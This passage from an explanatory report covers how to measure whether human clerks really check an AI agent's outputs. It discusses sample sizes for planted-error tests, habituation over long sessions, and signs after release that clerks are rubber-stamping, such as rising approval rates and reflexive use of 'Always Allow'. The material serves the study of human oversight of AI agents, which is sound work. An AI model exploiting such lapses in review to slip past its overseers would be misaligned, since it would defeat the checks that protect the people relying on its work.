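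Most studies of agents are much smaller. The Magentic-UI studies had 12 participants each, *Looks Fine to Me* had 36 and the experiment on alternative data analyses had 48. The median user study at leading conferences on human-computer interaction has 20 participants, according to *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026). If a study split 48 people into two groups and each person judged one planted error, it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people who caught the error.

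Small studies can do better than this by getting more judgements from each person. Two planted errors judged by the same clerk provide less information than two judged by different clerks, because a careful clerk is likely to catch both. If each clerk judges m planted errors per display, and ρ is the correlation between one clerk's judgements, separate groups need about 95 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m people each. If every clerk uses both displays, the test needs about 95 × (1 − ρ) / m people in total, because a clerk's general carefulness affects both displays equally and cancels out. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the totals are:

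| | One planted error per display | Five planted errors per display |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 190 people | 70 people |
| Everyone uses both displays | 76 people | 16 people |

The figure of 16 is optimistic because it holds only if the display helps every clerk equally and all errors are equally easy to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the errors differed greatly in how easy they were to spot. If the new display had come with the error about refunds and the old one with the error about back-to-back classes, the catch rates would have differed by 67 points even if the displays were equally good. Each error should therefore appear with the old display for half the clerks and with the new one for the rest. Half the clerks should also start with the old display and half with the new one, since people may improve with practice.

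The test also needs a variety of errors, because results from ten clerks who all judge the same two errors would mostly reflect how hard those two errors are. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that many experiments sample materials as well as people. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. A test for a 20-point difference can use fewer observations.

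A company can estimate how many participants it needs by running a small pilot and simulating larger tests from the results. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this with a pilot of 57 people and settled on 300.

Small tests are also easy to misread when they find no difference. In the last Magentic-UI study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design. If those judgements are treated as independent, the difference between designs is uncertain by roughly 28 percentage points either way, so the study couldn't rule out a 20-point improvement or a 20-point decline.

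### Letting habits form

A single session shows how people use a display while it is new and they know someone is watching. *SkillLens* (2026), a study of a tool for improving agents' instructions, acknowledges that its 40-minute sessions can't show whether the benefits last.

Frequent errors also keep people unusually alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a realistic test should consist mostly of correct outputs, which makes it longer. If 5% of the amounts are wrong, a clerk has to review 200 claims to see ten errors.

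Longer experiments are feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study with 12 AI conversations over three weeks, and 84% of participants completed them all. With the same dropout rate, the company would have to recruit 113 people per group to finish with 95. A test like this has no established number of sessions, so the company should compare catch rates from session to session and continue until they level off.

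### Warning signs after release

After release, the company no longer knows which amounts are wrong, but it can see how clerks behave. Behavior that suggests they have stopped checking could also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that separates the two |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve nearly everything | The agent is nearly always right | Have someone rework a random sample of approved claims |
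| Review time falls | Clerks have become quicker, or the claims simpler | Compare catch rates on similar planted errors, early and late |
| Clerks never open the details | The default display shows all they need | See whether they catch planted errors without opening the details |
| Confidence doesn't fall when the agent's amounts are wrong | Clerks corrected the amounts before rating their confidence | Compare confidence in errors they missed with confidence in correct amounts they accepted |
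| Clerks turn on automatic approval | They have decided that the actions are harmless | Show them some of those actions later and ask which they would have refused |

An approval rate means little unless the company knows how accurate the agent is. If the agent gets 99% of amounts right, a careful clerk will approve about 99%. If it gets only 80% right and the clerk approves 98%, she is approving at least 18 of every 20 wrong amounts.

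Automatic approval is especially suspect. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss permission prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully.

Even in a large study, behaviour alone can leave the cause uncertain. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

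Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got into the habit of approving. They argue that people whose trust was justified would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely. That argument isn't conclusive, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and people with good grounds for trust can reasonably inspect less. The researchers didn't directly measure the code's quality, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had improved.

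Their figures also show how a log can be misread. The typical time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The code probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue, so the increase may not mean that people reviewed it more carefully. The company should therefore record how long a claim is open on the clerk's screen, not how long it takes to be approved.

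Planted errors are the most direct check because the company knows the right answers. It should tell clerks that some claims are tests, and software must remove the test claims before any are paid. Hickey and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the margin of error is at most about 1/√n, so 100 planted errors measure the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. At one planted error per 100 claims, that takes 10,000 claims, so a small company may need to combine results from several months.

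Reworking approved claims also finds kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But if someone reworks 100 randomly chosen approved claims and finds no errors, up to about 3% of all approved claims could still contain them.
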